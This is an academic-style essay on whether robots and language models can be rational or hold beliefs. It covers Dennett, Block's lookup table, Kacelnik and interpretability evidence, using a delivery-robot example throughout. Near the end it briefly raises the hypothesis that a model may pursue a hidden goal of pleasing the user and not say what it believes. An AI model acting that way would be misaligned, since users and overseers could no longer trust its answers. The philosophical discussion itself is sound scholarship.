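From the physical stance, the opponent works out the computer's move from the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, the opponent works out the move from the program, assuming that nothing is broken. From the intentional stance, the opponent works out what a good move would be, given the information the computer has, and predicts that move. This takes the least knowledge of the machine, but it assumes that the program is good as well as working. An opponent who expects good moves can't foresee a programming error that makes the computer give away its queen,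 though reading the program can reveal it.

*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and finally predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Suppose a trolley stands in the corridor in view of the delivery robot's sensors. The robot ought to believe that the corridor is blocked and, given its job, ought to want to reach the laboratory soon. An observer can therefore predict, without opening its casing, that the robot will take the loop.

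Such predictions are often less definite than this. Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that in chess the stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that would leave 3.

Dennett meant the intentional stance to ignore how an agent works internally. Stich reports Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a person called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally computes her actions quite differently, and her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Crediting all three with the same beliefs and desires predicts their actions equally well, so they can't be told apart from the intentional stance. This notion of behaviour is coarser than the one in bounded optimality, where a delay of a second can change an agent's score.

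### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett at first called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" that help people predict actions. This invites the reply that a fiction can't make anything rational. *Real Patterns* defends a "mild realism" between the views of two other philosophers, Jerry Fodor, who expected to find beliefs as structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which can't be found by cutting objects open but are a good way to represent real forces. He contrasted them with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

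Dennett explained what makes a pattern real using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots follow the rule "ten black, ten white, repeat", stating the rule takes far fewer. If some dots break the rule, the description also has to list those exceptions. The pattern is real as long as the rule and the exceptions together are shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

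Information theory shows how quickly the saving shrinks. If the printer flips each dot with probability *q*, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits, where

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Recording the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are flipped. With 25% flipped, it takes about 730 bits, so a faint pattern remains. With 50% flipped, it takes all 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

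Suppose a log records which of two routes the delivery robot took on each of 1,000 trips, along with its sensor readings before each trip. Listing the routes takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "it takes the route it can expect to be quicker" is right for 980 trips, specifying the 20 exceptions takes about 141 bits. Even if stating the rule takes another 300 bits, the total is about 441 bits, less than half the length of the list.

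However, a rule that doesn't mention goals might be just as short, such as "the robot turns left when the front sensor reads above 0.5". A short description therefore shows that the behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern is one of rational choice. If somebody moves the robot to a building where the loop starts on the right, the sensor rule fails, while the rule about the quicker route still holds.

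Dennett made a similar point in *True Believers*, which contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about one's insides, with the view that it is more like having style or talent, which depends on interpretation. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth but has never thought of anyone as wanting anything. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to buy wine on his way home with his boss, and predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can calculate this too, but has no idea how the Earthling did it. Dennett thought such patterns survive a great deal of physical variation, as quoted in *The intentional stance*, a page at Lancaster University. The husband could take another road or buy the wine in another shop, and the Earthling would still be right.

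### Beliefs and knowledge as engineering tools

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, came to a similar view for practical reasons. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He was willing to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or fine. He thought such descriptions were easiest to make precise for simple machines that people understand, and most useful for systems that they mostly don't.

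Allen Newell applied the idea to computer engineering in *The Knowledge Level* in 1982. Engineers already described a computer at several levels, from circuits up to programs that manipulate symbols. Newell added a level above the program, where an engineer describes only the system's knowledge, goals and possible actions. Behaviour at this level follows from what he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. An engineer can therefore say what a delivery robot should do before anyone has decided how to store its map.

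Newell admitted that this description is very incomplete. If both the corridor and the loop lead to the laboratory, the principle permits either, and the engineer has to add something about speed. He also defined knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to the agent for its behaviour to follow from the principle. This makes irrationality hard to find, because if the robot drives into a trolley, an observer can always say it didn't know the trolley was there.

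### Agents made of people

Newell's principle also doesn't address whether an agent's beliefs should be accurate or fit together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit cover both in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their account, which Laukyte (2017) summarises in *Artificial agents among us*, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by representing how things should be, and a capacity to process these states and act on them.

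They add three standards of rationality for how these states connect with the environment, with each other and with the agent's actions. A delivery robot fails the first if it believes the corridor is clear while a trolley stands in plain view. It fails the second if it believes the corridor is both clear and blocked. It fails the third if it wants to be quick and believes the loop is quicker, but takes the corridor anyway.

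List and Pettit developed these standards for groups such as companies, courts and states. Suppose a committee of three will buy a delivery robot if and only if it is affordable, safe and useful.

| | Affordable | Safe | Useful | Buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cai | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each member is consistent, but the majority isn't, because it accepts all three conditions and still votes against buying. The committee can avoid this by voting only on the conditions and drawing the conclusion from them. It will then be consistent, but it will buy a robot that no member thinks it should buy. List (2021) notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that in extreme cases a group can hold attitudes that no member shares.

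The rationality of a group is therefore separate from the rationality of its members. The committee's voting procedure still matters, because it determines whether the committee's judgements are consistent. But List and Pettit's standards apply only to the judgements, so a committee that reached the same judgements in some other way would meet them equally well. List concludes that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system whose hardware is social.

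### The thermostat that goes the wrong way

Laukyte extends List and Pettit's standards to artificial agents. She argues that if people judge companies by standards of rationality, even though a company has no conscious mind like a person's, they can judge machines by the same standards. An artificial agent's actions are either consistent or inconsistent with some piece of reasoning, and people can judge this without knowing how the agent arrived at them.

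Her example is a thermostat that senses 15 °C and is set to 25 °C, but sets the temperature at 10 °C. It has a representation and a motivation, but it connects them in a way that makes no sense, so it isn't a rational agent. She assumes that the thermostat isn't broken and that its designers meant it to reach the set temperature.

The second assumption relies on more than the response pattern. Suppose the thermostat always steers the room to 35 minus the number on its dial, so a setting of 25 leads to 10 °C and a setting of 15 leads to 20 °C. With the dial at 25, someone who watched only the room would say that the thermostat wants 10 °C and gets it. Someone who also watched the dial might say that it is mislabelled. To call the thermostat irrational, we have to know what the dial is for, which is a fact about the thermostat's design.

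Laukyte claims only that people can explain a thermostat's actions as if it were rational. She doesn't think that it really wants anything, or that a device is rational just because it carries out its instructions correctly. Nor does she think that passing a test of rationality is enough to give a thermostat rights, since she also requires an agent with rights to interact with others, be responsible and be a person in the legal or social sense.

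### Believers who make mistakes

In an essay first published in 1981, Stich argues that Dennett's ideal of rationality is too strong for real believers. As Stich reads him, an intentional system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Suppose an astronaut sets a spacecraft's controls wrongly because of an arithmetic mistake. Everyone understands the explanation that the astronaut had the right data but miscalculated. Dennett's notion of belief rules out this explanation, because an ideally rational system doesn't miscalculate. Stich adds that this notion would also make nonsense of the psychology of reasoning, which studies such mistakes.

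Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. One, the "hard line", keeps the ideal of rationality. If a prediction fails, the observer first looks for something the agent didn't know, or a goal the observer had overlooked, and gives up the intentional stance only as a last resort. Stich answers with a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. The boy isn't good at sums yet, and nobody concludes that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

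Stich grants that the hard line fits stranger failures. In one of his examples, a worker called Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. If Otto sees the light and does nothing, people start to look for a hidden motive.

The "soft line" allows for imperfect intentional systems. Dennett considered giving each system its own set of inferences. An ideal system's set would contain every valid inference, while a real system's would contain fewer, though it couldn't be empty. But he worried that any limit would be arbitrary, like a rule that a chess game is legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn about each other's limits from experience, but insisted that this knowledge only supplements a framework based on rationality.

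The soft line works quite well for artificial agents. Suppose a robot has time for only one inference before it must move. It believes that a trolley would block the corridor, and that the loop is quicker when the corridor is blocked. It sees a trolley and infers that the corridor is blocked, but has no time to conclude that the loop is quicker, so it drives straight on. A tester can discover this limit without examining the robot's internals, by giving it problems that need one inference, then two, then three. The limit isn't arbitrary, because it predicts the robot's behaviour better than any other limit would. Whether the robot is rational to drive on is a separate question, which by the standard of bounded optimality depends on whether its machine could have run a better program.

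Stich prefers to drop the ideal. He argues that people ascribe beliefs by asking how similar someone's state is to one they might be in themselves. This explains why bizarre mistakes make it hard to ascribe beliefs, while familiar ones don't. It also has the odd consequence that a machine that made fewer but stranger mistakes than people would be harder to credit with beliefs.

Dennett later avoided part of the objection by declining to define rationality. Datteri reports that Dennett said only that it isn't logical consistency or believing every consequence of one's beliefs. Dennett therefore doesn't have to defend the most implausible version of the ideal, but the intentional stance becomes vaguer. Datteri points out that two observers with different ideas of what is rational may take this stance towards the same robot and predict different actions.

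### Mental states without rationality

Datteri's own objection is that people can credit a robot with mental states without expecting it to act rationally on them. Suppose three people watching a robotic vacuum cleaner agree that it believes its battery is low and its docking station is in the kitchen, and that it wants to recharge. One of them expects it to do whatever is most rational. Another could, without inconsistency, expect it to do the least rational thing. A third might predict its behaviour without any idea of rationality, relying only on the rule that if it wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.

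The rule of reasoning that someone attributes to a robot could even be a fallacy. They might expect the robot to infer "today is Friday" from "today is laundry day" and "if today is Friday, it is laundry day". They would be attributing to it both beliefs and an invalid way of reasoning.

People can also expect a system to behave rationally without ascribing mental states to it. Datteri's example is the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis". The researcher works out which behaviour would be best given a system's goal, environment and computational limits, much as Lieder and Griffiths do. A researcher could do this for a thermostat without saying that it desires anything.

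Datteri thinks research on how people see robots has missed this distinction. In the best-developed questionnaire, people see 34 scenarios with a humanoid robot called iCub and choose between two descriptions of what it is doing, one that mentions mental states and one that doesn't. This measures whether people credit the robot with a mind, but not whether they expect it to act sensibly. A pedestrian might believe that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting anyone and still not trust it to stop at the crossing.

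The objection also affects the pattern view itself. If the third observer predicts the vacuum cleaner's behaviour as well as the first, then the first observer's success in predicting it from its beliefs is no evidence that it is rational. But their predictions can differ in new situations. Suppose somebody puts a bin in front of the docking station in the kitchen, and the vacuum cleaner knows of another station in the hall. The third observer's rule still predicts a trip to the kitchen, while the assumption that the vacuum cleaner is rational predicts a trip to the hall. If it goes to the hall, the third observer has to add a rule, and probably another for the next obstacle, while the assumption of rationality covers both cases. The assumption is then worth making by Dennett's own test, because it gives a shorter description. If the vacuum cleaner goes to the kitchen and keeps bumping into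 the bin, assuming that it is rational makes the predictions worse.

### Whether "as if" is enough

Laukyte's caveat raises the more basic worry that a machine may behave as if it were rational without being rational, just as an actor can behave as if drunk without being drunk.

Dennett answers that no further fact about belief or agency is missing. To be an intentional system is to be usefully predictable in this way in many situations. A defender could add that the actor does behave differently from a drunk over a wide enough range of situations, since the actor can walk straight once the play is over.

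List thinks Dennett's view makes agency depend too much on the observer. He keeps Dennett's test but treats it as evidence of agency, not as the definition. In his view, an agent must actually have representations, motivations and the capacity to act on them. His 2021 paper argues that if people can't explain a company's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as the success of theories of gravity is a reason to believe in gravity. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent doesn't help explain what they do, so the argument gives no reason to believe that they are one.

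List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies this to the charge that a language model's answers don't reflect stable beliefs because they can change with the user or the wording of the prompt. He quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who say that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, accurate internal states might help it predict, so it could acquire beliefs as a by-product. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of places and times inside language models that stayed much the same when the prompts changed.

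This evidence comes from inside the models, so List thinks more than outward behaviour is worth examining. But the evidence is incomplete. A model may represent where cities are but not use this information to pursue any goal, and Hofweber and colleagues would say that a state can help a model predict text without having the function of being true.

List argues that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level wrong, in reply to sceptics who say an AI system is really just an algorithm. A person is also a mass of firing neurons, but nobody explains how people vote by listing neurons. List counts a belief or intention as a real cause of an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. If a robot takes the loop every morning, even when the corridor is clear, any belief it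 has that the corridor is blocked fails the first condition and isn't why it goes round.

List is stricter than Dennett about simple systems. He sees no need to treat a thermostat or a chess computer as an agent that makes choices, because a simpler explanation is available. For example, one can describe the chess computer as a function that takes each position to the next. But he concedes in a footnote that this explanation may still rely on the idea of choice if stating the function requires the program's own measure of a good move. That seems true of chess, where nobody could write out the function position by position.

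Stich supports the "as if" worry with an example from Dennett. Dennett admitted that if some apparent people turned out to be puppets remotely controlled by Martians, we would have to reconsider who is a believer. But the puppets would be as predictable as before, so if the pattern were enough, the discovery shouldn't matter. A defender can reply that the beliefs belong to the Martians, or to Martian and puppet together. Similarly, if a person in another room steers the delivery robot, its good choices are the operator's. The reply is sensible, but it requires finding out what produces the behaviour, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary. It also doesn't help with a lookup table, which produces the whole pattern without an operator.

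## The view that inner organisation matters

A lookup table is the hardest case for the view that the pattern of behaviour is enough for rationality, because it can reproduce everything a reasoning agent does without doing any reasoning. John McCarthy mentioned such a machine in passing in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block built a full argument on it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wrote about intelligence, but he used the word to mean "something like the possession of thought or reason", so his argument also applies to rationality in any sense that requires reasoning.

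Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. Bounded optimality also makes rationality depend on an agent's constitution, since the agent's machine limits which programs it can run, but unlike psychologism it does not rule out a lookup table.

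### Block's lookup table

Block starts by strengthening the view he wants to refute. The Turing test relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking its replies according to key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a definition on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He grants for the sake of argument that somebody can define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence. He prefers "capacity" to "disposition" because a machine that believes it should hide its intelligence may still be intelligent.

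He then imagines programmers who list every possible one-hour conversation in which one of the speakers always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and again types the next one. The argument runs as follows:

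1. If the right pattern of responses is enough for intelligence, then anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent.
2. A machine could have this capacity just by searching a list of stored conversations.
3. That machine isn't intelligent. It only matches strings of text, and any thinking behind its replies was done by its programmers.
4. Therefore the right pattern isn't enough, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

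One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 3 and saying that the machine is intelligent. Dennett's test does not exclude it, since we can predict its replies as well as a person's by treating it as a rational agent. But suppose a random process had filled the list and happened to write a sensible reply every time. Nobody would have done any thinking at any stage, yet a defender of the pattern view would still have to call the machine intelligent.

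Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man who courts somebody by reciting poetry that another person whispers to him. But a real poet could have spoken the same lines. The two men differ in where their words come from, which an observer who has only the response pattern can't know. Ben-Yami's reply therefore seems to need a broader notion of behaviour than the one Block attacks.

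### Whether an impossible machine proves anything

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose it only has to answer single inputs of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of entries it needs is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even with one entry per atom, the table could not cover every input of 18 tokens. An hour's conversation might be 10,000 tokens long, and covering every input of that length would take about 10<sup>47,000</sup> entries.

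Block answers the objection that the machine proves nothing about real agents by arguing that it only has to be logically possible, because his opponents make a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including cases that the laws of physics rule out.

This answer works against a definition, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for any agent we will ever meet. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. If it replies sensibly to nearly all inputs of 100 tokens, it can't store a separate reply for each, so it must use the same parts for many different inputs. Its behaviour is then strong evidence about its organisation, and a theorem covered in the next section similarly links general competence to an internal model of the world. However, Block can accept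 that behaviour is a sign of the right organisation. A defender of the definition could also add a requirement that the agent reply sensibly without using an astronomically long list, but this condition is already about how the agent works inside.

An engineer could build the lookup-table twin of a simple map-searching robot. If the delivery robot has ten yes-or-no sensors and acts only on their current readings, its table needs 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, entries. The table becomes impossible to build only when the robot has to remember a lot. If its action depends on the last 50 sets of readings, the table needs 2<sup>500</sup> entries, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>.

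Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not lookup tables in this sense. They memorise some of their training text word for word, but only a limited amount, and they produce text that wasn't in it. A more plausible worry is that they succeed only on tasks that closely resemble their training examples. Similarly, a student who has learned a recipe for every type of exam question can answer new questions but may be lost when the format changes. Millière and Buckner therefore treat a good score as fallible evidence of an underlying ability. They treat a bad score as fallible evidence that the ability is missing, since something unrelated to it may have caused the failure.

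### The wrong organisation, not the wrong material

Most people who hold this view don't think it matters what a machine is made of. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us, and then psychologists discover that their minds work quite differently from ours, as if a designer had made different engineering choices. For example, one design might draw inferences directly from English sentences. Another might first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical form obvious, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds the work of translation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent.

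Psychologism therefore excludes some ways of producing behaviour but allows many others. A robot that searches a map can count as rational whether its computer is made of silicon or brass, but a robot that uses a lookup table cannot, even if the table is made of neurons.

John Searle is the main exception, since he thinks that a computer's physical make-up matters too. Block himself has doubts about functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, partly because of a thought experiment in which a crowd of tiny people run a human-looking body and together imitate the organisation of a human mind. Some functionalists reply that such a creature would be intelligent, because differences inside it that don't affect behaviour are irrelevant. If psychologism is true, they can't give that reply. But psychologism doesn't imply that the creature lacks a mind, and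 someone can accept the lookup table argument without taking a view on the tiny people.

### Kacelnik's three meanings

In 2006 the biologist Alex Kacelnik separated three things that people mean when they ask whether an animal is rational.

| Meaning | What makes the animal rational | Who mostly uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | It reaches its beliefs or actions by reasoning. | Philosophers and psychologists |
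| Consistency | Its choices maximise a single utility function. | Economists |
| Biological fitness | Its behaviour favours the survival of its genes in the conditions its species evolved in. | Biologists |

Only the first meaning is directly about inner organisation, and it is the one that a lookup table fails.

An animal can meet one of these standards and fail another. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, discuss work by Kacelnik and two colleagues on animals that sometimes choose a poorer source of food to check whether it has changed. Their choices look intransitive, but checking is good for them. A moth that always flies towards the brightest light is perfectly consistent, but it can die by flying into an open flame.

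The delivery robot can be in the same position as the animals that check. Suppose building work has blocked the corridor, so that trying it takes 120 seconds, while the loop takes 70. The robot has 20 more trips to make, and it assigns a 10% chance to the work being finished and the corridor being back to 40 seconds. If the corridor is still blocked, checking wastes 50 seconds, for an expected loss of 45 seconds. If it is open, the robot saves 30 seconds on each of 20 trips, for an expected gain of 60 seconds, so it should check. An observer who knows only the routes will see it choose the loop one day and the corridor the next.

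An agent can also be rational by process without being rational by consistency or biological fitness, and vice versa. The sphex wasp's routine of checking its burrow presumably serves it well when no entomologist interferes, but it involves no reasoning. The job candidate with cyclic preferences reasoned backwards without a mistake but was still inconsistent. A person who decides after careful thought never to have children may be rational by process and by consistency, but not by biological fitness.

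Artificial agents usually don't reproduce, so the biological meaning of rationality doesn't literally apply to them. The closest substitute for reproductive success is probably the score that training improved, but a good score doesn't show that the agent reasons.

### Acting for reasons

The case for judging by process comes mostly from the philosophy of action. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes its "core tenet" as the view that agents act on the basis of reasons, which explain what they do. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the agent can say why they did it, even if they didn't think about the reason at the time. Donald Davidson and other causal theorists add that the agent's reasons, usually a belief and a desire, must be among the causes of the action.

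Davidson argued that somebody can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose two office workers both want more exercise and both take the stairs. One does so for the exercise, while the other has forgotten about exercise and is avoiding somebody in the lift. The desire for exercise explains only the first worker's choice. Block similarly says, in a chapter used for MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), that the same motions might be a throw or "a dance to get the ants off", depending on their mental cause.

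The belief and desire must also cause the action in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They cause the movement, but he isn't acting for a reason.

Something similar could happen to a robot. Suppose its job is to arrive quickly, and it stores the information that the corridor is blocked. If it uses this information to compare the corridor with the loop on the left, and then turns left, it turns for a reason. If storing the information overheats its processor and the heat jams its wheels to the left, the information causes the same turn by accident. An observer could discover the accident by moving the robot to a building where the loop is on the right, because the robot would still turn left.

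A complete lookup table can't be detected this way, because it has the right entry for that building too. The difference appears only when someone changes the robot's insides. Changing one entry in the table changes one response, whereas changing the map-searching robot's record of the corridor from "clear" to "blocked" reroutes every trip that would have used the corridor. A single stored item guides many actions in ways that make sense given its content. On the view that rationality means acting for reasons, this is roughly what it takes for a belief to produce behaviour, and nothing in the table works like this.

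The requirement may be too strong if an agent must be able to put its reasons into words. Wong notes that philosophers used to think action required language, and that this view has been heavily criticised for holding every agent to the standard of healthy adult humans. He also describes the field's usual method, which is to start with systems that are clearly agents, find out how they are organised, and generalise. When applied to machines, this method could turn a peculiarity of human design into a requirement. Block's Martians are a useful check, since a requirement that excluded them would be suspect.

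### What researchers find inside language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into two questions, whether the models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if one of its internal states represents that thing and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

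| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world. | Researchers can read the state of an Othello board from a network's activations. |
| Causal power | These states affect what the system does. | Editing the activations changes which moves the network predicts. |
| Ordinary reasoning | The states lead to outputs in ways that resemble everyday reasoning. | GPT-4 judges whether an object is a mop much as people do, from its structure, its use and why somebody made it. |
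| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented. | Models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that partly matches human perception of colour. |
| Selection | Something like evolution selected the states for what they do. | Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. |

The Othello experiment is the most useful here because it tests inner organisation directly. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program whose only input is the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

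This result alone didn't show that the model used a representation of the board, because a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves in the activations. The researchers therefore edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new one. This is the same test as changing the robot's record of the corridor. They also trained a model on data that left out all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games.

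Other researchers have traced longer chains of steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote poetry, features for possible rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. It also used many of the same features for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese.

Some sceptics say that language models only memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein reply by citing an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, in which a small network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first the network got every training example right and most new ones wrong, because it had memorised the examples. Later in training it developed a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle, and then it lost the memorised answers. Its answers to the training examples were correct before and after the change, so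 only testing it on new examples or examining its internals could show that it had gone from something like a lookup table to calculating the answers.

Later work, however, suggests that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this makes the model look less like a mind. They also say that the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

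Their case for the selection condition is the most open to dispute. They argue that training selects for representing the world because this helps with predicting text, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think that is enough. The experiments can't settle this disagreement about what the states are for, because they only test what the states do.

### Why dispositions to act remain open

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. They think this matters for representationalists too, since a belief has to guide behaviour.

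They dismiss the objection that a language model can't act because it only produces text. A person who could communicate only in writing would still have beliefs and desires, and some models control robot arms. Coding agents provide better evidence because they divide large tasks into smaller ones, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. It seems natural to describe this behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs.

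Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence from games is weaker. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In an experiment published in 2024, an older ChatGPT model made more generous offers if it had already played the second role, while its successor's offers didn't change. Goldstein and Levinstein take this kind of behaviour to suggest that models can use game theory. But earlier text in a conversation could change a model's offers even if the model isn't reasoning strategically.

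They also list three features of current agents that count against beliefs and desires:

- A user sets the agent's goal.
- The agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones.
- Its tendencies come from several stages of training and instruction that may pull in different directions.

The first argument is not very convincing, because employees also get many of their goals from other people. The third is more serious, because a patchwork of tendencies may not amount to a set of desires.

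Goldstein and Levinstein think the biggest problem is instability. If a slightly different prompt leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess in one and writing a poem in another. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

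Both replies could excuse too much. If any two conflicting answers can come from two agents, no model is ever inconsistent, so the first reply needs an independent way to count agents. If any answer can be insincere, no answer is evidence of what the model believes, so the second reply needs evidence of the hidden goal. Goldstein and Levinstein call for tests of how well a model's strategies in games hold up when the prompt changes. They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists like Dennett, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states but still have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people.

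### Deep and shallow concepts

How much inner organisation matters may depend on the mental state. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls a concept "deep" if it applies only when a particular kind of mechanism is at work, and "shallow" if whether it applies depends little on the mechanism.

His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. By some estimates, around 4% of people report little or none of it. Many of them can still do tasks that other people do by rotating an object in their minds, though they are slower and more accurate. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Nausea is even deeper, since it depends on human physiology. Belief and desire are comparatively shallow, because people usually ascribe them based on long-term behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say that the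 friend believes eating meat is wrong, without examining the friend's brain.

Some philosophers think belief depends on how a system is organised inside. Fodor required thoughts to have parts that can be recombined, as words can in a sentence. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that evidence against a belief normally puts the believer in an unpleasant state, which seems unlikely in a language model. Shevlin replies that how much inner detail a theory of belief should include depends on what one wants to explain. Vertebrates and insects use different kinds of light-sensitive cells, so a theory of vertebrate vision should mention the vertebrate kind, while a theory of animal vision has to cover both. Similarly, a theory of human belief could include features that a theory of belief in general leaves out. He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions,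 such as how well a state responds to evidence and how widely the system uses it in reasoning. A language model could then have something like beliefs, while a chess computer's states would be much less belief-like.

Shevlin's distinction also applies to the word "rational". It is a shallow concept in Kacelnik's consistency sense and a deeper one in his process sense, though the process sense requires a certain kind of mechanism rather than a certain kind of body. Someone could therefore attribute beliefs to a language model because of its behaviour and still deny that it acts rationally on them.

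### Why the inside needs behaviour to interpret it

Even someone who thinks rationality depends entirely on inner organisation has to work out what a system's inner states are. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this requires observing the system in many different situations.

The main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for instance, may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance also varies with what is at stake. Both affect what a system does, and both may be fairly coherent, so a state that a probe finds tracking "true" and "false" could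 be either one.

Probes may also find what researchers expect to find. In later work on Othello, the results changed a lot when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe meant to detect whether a model represents a claim as true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it.

Friedman and Duede raise the same problem for intentions. When a model plans to end a line with one rhyming word, another possible rhyme can still influence how it writes the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan the way people are. But people often keep a Plan B open and choose how to carry out Plan A with that in mind. The features for the two rhymes aren't enough to show which description is right.

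They take a lesson from research on electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals across the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching the fish hunt that those signals were mainly for communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tested the narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

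Friedman and Duede would start with behaviour, though they don't reject research on the insides of models. They think we can leave aside whether models have mental states for many practical purposes. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to trust a model with a task, but it doesn't answer Block's objection, because a lookup table could behave correctly in every situation they might test.

Their argument shows how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose an engineer finds a state in the delivery robot that seems to mean "the corridor is blocked". The engineer can keep the sensor readings the same and change only the cargo. If the state appears when the robot carries hot coffee and disappears when it carries mail, it is probably a precaution rather than a belief. To learn this, the engineer has to vary the situation and look inside the robot at the same time.

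## Whether behaviour reveals an agent's goals and beliefs

Suppose the delivery robot takes the loop when its sensors show that the corridor is clear. That was a bad choice if its goal is to arrive soon, but it may have been a good one if its goal is to take a scenic route. Judging the choice therefore requires knowing the goal. Someone who judges agents by behaviour alone has to infer the goal from behaviour too, while someone who thinks inner organisation matters can also look inside the robot.

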